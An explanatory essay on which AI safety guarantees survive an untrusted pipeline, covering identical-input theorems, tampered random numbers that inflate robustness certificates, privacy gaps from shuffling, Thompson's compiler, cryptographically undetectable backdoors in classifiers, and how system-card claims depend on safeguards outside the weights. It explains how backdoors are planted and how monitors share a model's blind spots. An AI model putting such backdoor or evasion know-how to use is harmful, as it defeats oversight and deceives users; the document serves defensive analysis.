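In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Natanzi and Tang describe it as a source of common vocabulary and categories of defence. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC, 2025) uses the taxonomy's codes in its guidance on AI supply chains to classify poisoned data, altered models and malicious model files. It wrote the guidance with agencies from seven other countries, including the US, the UK and Japan.

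The guidance, which the agency updated in March 2026, recommends many of the measures above. It advises organisations to keep a registry of model versions they have tested and approved, quarantine outside data, use file formats that can't run code and ask suppliers for inventories. It warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication. It also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't name them, so these claims add little to the public record of incidents.

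The G7 list is voluntary as well. So far governments have put more effort into inventories than into checks on training. In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced an earlier US list of requirements for ordinary software inventories, with support from agencies in several other countries.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, inventories or any other particular method. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 list could help companies meet some of the Act's requirements.

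Those requirements are not yet in force for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

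## What safety guarantees still hold when the pipeline is untrusted

The EU's requirements apply to a whole AI system, but developers usually gather their evidence by testing particular versions of it. In a chat system, each request passes through a template, encoder, model and decoder. If a developer sends 1,000 randomly chosen prompts through all four and finds no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below about 0.3%. That bound applies only to the combination of components tested. If someone then replaces the template, the developer has no test results for the new system. The old results may still be a good guide, but only if there is a separate reason to think the change doesn't matter.

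Some guarantees depend on fewer parts of the system. For example, nameless tokenization guarantees that users can't write control tokens. This guarantee depends on the encoder's table, not the model's weights, so it still holds after retraining.

A guarantee's strength also depends on the kind of evidence behind it. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so it fails only where an assumption is false. A statistical certificate comes from random samples and holds with a stated probability, provided the samples were random in the required way. A behavioural test covers only the inputs someone tried, so an attacker can change what happens on other inputs without affecting the test results.

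### Inputs that arrive identical

Suppose a program shrinks an image by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels. The pairs (10, 20) and (20, 10) both become 15, although the darker pixel is on the left in the first pair and on the right in the second. A model that receives only the 15 cannot distinguish the two pairs, so it can only guess which side the darker pixel was on.

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove the general version. Let s(x) be everything that remains of image x after some stage of processing. If

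s(x₀) = s(x₁)

and the same question has opposite answers for the two images, every model has the same probability of answering "yes" to both. Its average accuracy on the pair is therefore exactly one half. Asking the model to look again, reason for longer or vote among many attempts can't improve on this. Neither can a second model that checks the first, if it sees the same data.

The theorem assumes that later stages get all their information about the image from s(x). It also assumes that the question and settings are the same for both images, and that any randomness doesn't depend on which image is used. To check a real pair of images, the researchers compare cryptographic hashes of everything the image processor passes on, including details such as the image's shape. They have to assume that their list of these details is complete. The match must be exact, because if the processed versions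 differ even slightly, some possible model could produce different outputs for them.

Real resizing software can turn two different images into exactly the same output. With simple averaging, adding 1 to one pixel and subtracting 1 from its neighbour leaves the average unchanged. Real resizing routines use more complicated weights, but many store them as whole numbers, so researchers could search for whole-number patterns that cancel out exactly. For bicubic scaling to half size, the smallest is (1, −3, 3, −1). A pattern also has to fit in an ordinary image, where two pixel values can differ by at most 255. For Lanczos scaling to half size, every pattern contains a number of at least 63,150, so none fits.

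The researchers examined 20 image processor configurations, all with bicubic scaling. Seventeen allowed such pairs, and all of these shrank images by a whole-number ratio. The other three used fractional ratios, and the researchers proved that their construction could not produce a pair in those cases, although the proof doesn't rule out pairs made in some other way.

They then built 45 pairs of images for three vision-language models. In every pair, the two images were identical by the time they reached the model, but none of 147 control attempts produced a match. The researchers measured the models' scores for 18 of the pairs and found no difference between the two images in any of them.

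This is a measurement tool, not an attack. When a model gets a question about an image wrong, it may have reasoned badly or never received the relevant detail. With these pairs, the researchers know the detail was missing, so they can test whether a system wastes effort on more reasoning. They created the pairs artificially by resizing 200 benchmark images to suitable dimensions, which produced 48 valid pairs, only eight of them with clearly legible marks. They did not measure how often missing detail causes ordinary errors.

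The theorem implies that a monitor that reads the same processed image as the model it supervises has the same blind spots, so a check on what the user uploaded has to come before the resize. Choosing a better scaling routine is not enough, because even area scaling, a good defence against image-scaling attacks, allows exact matches at the whole-number ratios the researchers tested.

### Certificates that depend on random numbers

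Randomised smoothing is a way to certify that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's answer. Software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with spread σ, no change smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter that answer. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The software can only estimate the probabilities from its samples, so the certificate comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9%.

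Suppose someone alters the noise so that the classifier gives its usual answer more often, and the estimates become 0.99 and 0.01. The radius rises to 0.58, although the classifier is as fragile as before. The formula is still correct, but the noise no longer meets the formula's assumption.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered NumPy's default random number generator and then certified 500 small photographs with a standard classifier. Their strongest attack inflated the certified radius by more than 1.5 times for 28% of the images that could be compared, and by 81 times in the most extreme case. Earlier research on a larger set of photographs had found a 53% chance of finding an adversarial example within twice the true radius, so a user who trusted an inflated certificate could badly overestimate the classifier's robustness.

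No single version of the attack both reached the factor of 81 and was hard to detect, though the paper's abstract mentions the two together. The strongest version failed the simplest of NIST's standard randomness tests in all 1,000 runs. The version that was hardest to distinguish from normal noise inflated the radius by a factor of at most about six, and by a factor of more than 1.5 for 7% of images. Three of NIST's 15 tests detected it, but only with samples of more than 100,000 bits, far above the 100 bits that NIST recommends as a minimum for those tests.

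An attacker would need deep access to do this, but Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency got a backdoored generator into an official standard. They recommend testing the noise that an application actually uses. Cryptographers mainly need unpredictable numbers, while randomised smoothing needs numbers that accurately follow a bell curve, so a generator can be good enough for one but not the other.

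### Privacy proofs and the data loader

A data loader can invalidate a privacy guarantee without any attacker. Differential privacy puts a number on the influence of any one person's record. If X and X′ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible results

P(result from X is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from X′ is in S) + δ

where δ is tiny. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1.96, a result can be about seven times as likely with the record as without it, ignoring δ. With ε = 10.99, it can be more than 59,000 times as likely.

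The usual proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which the software decides independently, for each batch, whether to include each record. Most training software instead shuffles the records and cuts them into equal batches, which is faster. The difference matters even with four records and two batches. After a shuffle, someone who learns that Ana's record is not in the first batch knows that it is in the second. With Poisson sampling, it might be in neither, so the observer learns less.

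Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how large the gap can be. For one noise level and 10,000 training steps, the proof for Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96, but with shuffling the true value is above 10.99. These are worst-case figures for a simplified version of training in which the observer sees every noisy update.

Tests of actual training found smaller gaps. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited models by trying to infer from the training results whether a particular record had been included. With a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100, the audit put the real value for a small image classifier at 3.46 or more. With batches of 1,000, it gave 0.96, within the claimed limit. Across all tests with standard shuffling, the largest gap was about fourfold, and gaps often appeared only with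 small batches and well-informed attackers. Annamalai and colleagues argue that these gaps still matter, because differential privacy is supposed to hold for all settings and against the worst possible attacker.

Two shortcuts in shuffling weakened privacy further. With one of them, training that claimed an ε of 0.1 had an actual ε of at least 1.00. The researchers found these shortcuts in 2.6% of the public code repositories they examined, which were for ordinary, non-private training. Shuffling itself remains common in private training, according to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026).

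This problem arises when developers have proved a guarantee for one procedure but run a different one. Unlike the malicious data ordering tested on image classifiers, it can happen even when every file is genuine and every developer is honest.

Other mismatches come from programming errors. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that weakened the promised guarantees. Their tool runs a program with the same random numbers on two datasets that differ in one person's record, and looks for differences where that record should have no influence. It also checks whether one record changes a calculation by more than the program's declared limit, which determines how much noise to add.

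A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would not replace this tool. Cebere and colleagues note that such proofs show only that the software followed the intended algorithm, which may itself add too little noise.

### Thompson's compiler

Checking the source code also has limits. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that miscompiled the Unix login program so that it accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice the code that did this, so Thompson added a second step.

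The compiler was written in its own language, so people used the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source code too, and insert both pieces of malicious code whenever it compiled itself. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who used the infected compiler to build a new one from the clean source would get another infected compiler.

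Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He assumes that the attacker got an infected compiler into use and that everyone builds later versions of the compiler with it. His argument proves that clean source code does not guarantee a clean program, but it leaves open whether other methods could detect the infection.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, proposes a method that can detect a compromised compiler by using a second, unrelated one. In the simplest case, a defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. The first result will normally differ from the suspect compiler, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if the suspect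 is clean, the first result should behave the same way, so the second result should match the suspect exactly.

Wheeler proved that a match means the program corresponds to its source, and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. The proof assumes that the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that the second compiler contains no malicious code that affects this test. Wheeler stresses that a match only lets people find out what the compiler does by reading its source, which may still be harmful.

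That helps less with a trained model, because no readable source specifies what the weights should do. Even if a defender repeats the training and gets identical weights, they still have to work out how the model will behave.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a customer could find a backdoor by examining the finished model. They imagined a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. With a backdoor in the classifier, the company could secretly sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

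Their first result applies to any classifier, provided the customer can only send it inputs and read the answers. The company adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. Only the company can make these signatures, so no efficient test will find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). It does not show that the check would stay hidden from someone who studied the weights.

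In the second result, the customer sees the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. This result covers only certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main case, the software chooses the first layer at random and trains only the output layer. The company follows the training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers, so that a secret change to the input flips the sign of every hidden feature. If three features contribute 2, −1 and 3, they total 4 and the classifier approves the loan. Flipping every sign changes the total to −4, and the classifier refuses the loan.

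The proof for this network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve even approximately. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar assumptions. A related construction, for another network with one hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

Neither result shows that any existing model has a backdoor. The second doesn't cover deep networks or language models whose layers all change during training, so the paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad for a customer who can read the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that later work extended the result to arbitrary networks and language models, but that work relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

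Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the secret key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no real advantage.

The paper's own construction does give the owner an advantage in some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random layer that compresses the input, the later layers must keep differences between inputs within set limits, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The owner can then change any input in a way that leaves the output almost unchanged, which nobody else can do efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Stronger compression makes the altered network harder for any test to distinguish from an unaltered one, even with unlimited computing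 power. But ordinary language models learn their first layer during training, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

A developer may be able to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. Replaying the training won't help if the attacker chose the seed, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. They also prove that a form of smoothing can neutralise a backdoor whose changes to the input are small compared with the added noise. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it, and smoothing also needs a trustworthy random number generator.

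*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that defenders can remove a backdoor without finding it, if the correct labels nearly follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a linear function. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that defence is impossible with realistic computing power for families of functions rich enough to disguise how a program works.

### What published safety claims assume

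Claims about alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, depend mostly on behavioural tests. Developers publish the results in reports called system cards, which accompany new models. The cards for two of Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much these claims depend on software outside the weights.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a small group of trusted partners and lacks some of those safeguards.

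According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when a safeguard triggers, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A claim about the product therefore depends on both models and the software that chooses between them.

Anthropic also applies results from one configuration to the other. The card reports how well Mythos 5, "and by extension Fable 5", resisted malicious attacks while acting as an agent. This is reasonable if the extra safeguards only block requests, but it relies on an assumption about the surrounding software rather than a separate measurement.

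Some of the safety fixes are also outside the weights. Anthropic found that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that parts of its child safety needed improvement. It says changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, largely fixed these problems, and that it is working on them in training for future models. A company that builds another product on the same model, with its own system prompt, can't assume its product has the same protection.

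The next release followed a similar pattern. Anthropic assessed the overall risk of Mythos 5.1 and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards carried over from an earlier Fable model. The weights have this dangerous ability in both configurations, so the claim that Fable 5.1 is safe to release depends heavily on the safeguards working.

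Changes to safeguards can make earlier findings out of date. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card to say that certain concerns about the model's own welfare applied to a previous version of the safeguards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company had also planned safeguards, hidden from users, that would have altered the prompt or steered the model for some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, after strong criticism. If it had gone ahead, outside researchers testing Fable 5 on those topics would have unknowingly measured the effect of the hidden changes.

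All these claims also assume that the tokenizer, template and serving software work as they did during testing. Anthropic's accidental serving faults in 2025 show that this is not always true.

### Ordinary security or a claim about the whole system?

One response is that pipeline attacks are an ordinary software security problem, and known remedies are enough. Someone who can replace a tokenizer or a random number generator has already broken in, and signatures, code review, pinned versions and isolation exist to prevent that. In recorded attacks, the attackers have mostly wanted passwords and computing time, as they do when they attack other software. Problems that once looked hopeless have also proved manageable. Wheeler found a practical check for Thompson's attack, and Cebere and colleagues found privacy bugs with a tool that developers can run alongside their usual tests.

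Security measures protect the software a developer intended to run, but some guarantees fail even when that software runs unaltered. A signed and reviewed data loader that shuffles records will still weaken a privacy guarantee if the proof assumes Poisson sampling. A volunteer can quantize a model correctly and still activate behaviour that tests of the full-precision model missed. Security teams can't protect an assumption unless they know that a guarantee depends on it.

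Others would say that an alignment claim must cover the whole deployed system, since that is what people use. Dahiya and colleagues similarly urge developers to consider "the whole technical stack" when securing a system. Anthropic's reliance on system prompts and a fallback model supports this view, because testing the weights alone would evaluate a product that most customers never use.

Deployed systems change constantly. A company with four templates, three quantized versions and two serving programs has 24 combinations to test, and a fifth template would add six more. If every change invalidated every safety claim, the claims would be out of date before anyone finished the tests. Other developers who build on a model also need to know something about the weights themselves.

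This objection is stronger for claims that a model reliably refuses than for claims that it has dangerous knowledge. The experiments with missing control tokens showed that a change of format alone can make a model comply, so claims about refusal need to cover the whole deployed system. A test that finds dangerous knowledge in the weights remains relevant whatever template the system uses, so warnings about what a model is able to do can often rest on the weights.

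Developers could list the parts on which each safety claim depends, record a hash of each part, and say which tests they will repeat when one changes. Ordinary security measures would then have to protect those parts from changes, and customers could use attestation to check some of them. For Fable 5, the list would have to include the safeguards, the system prompt and Opus 4.8.
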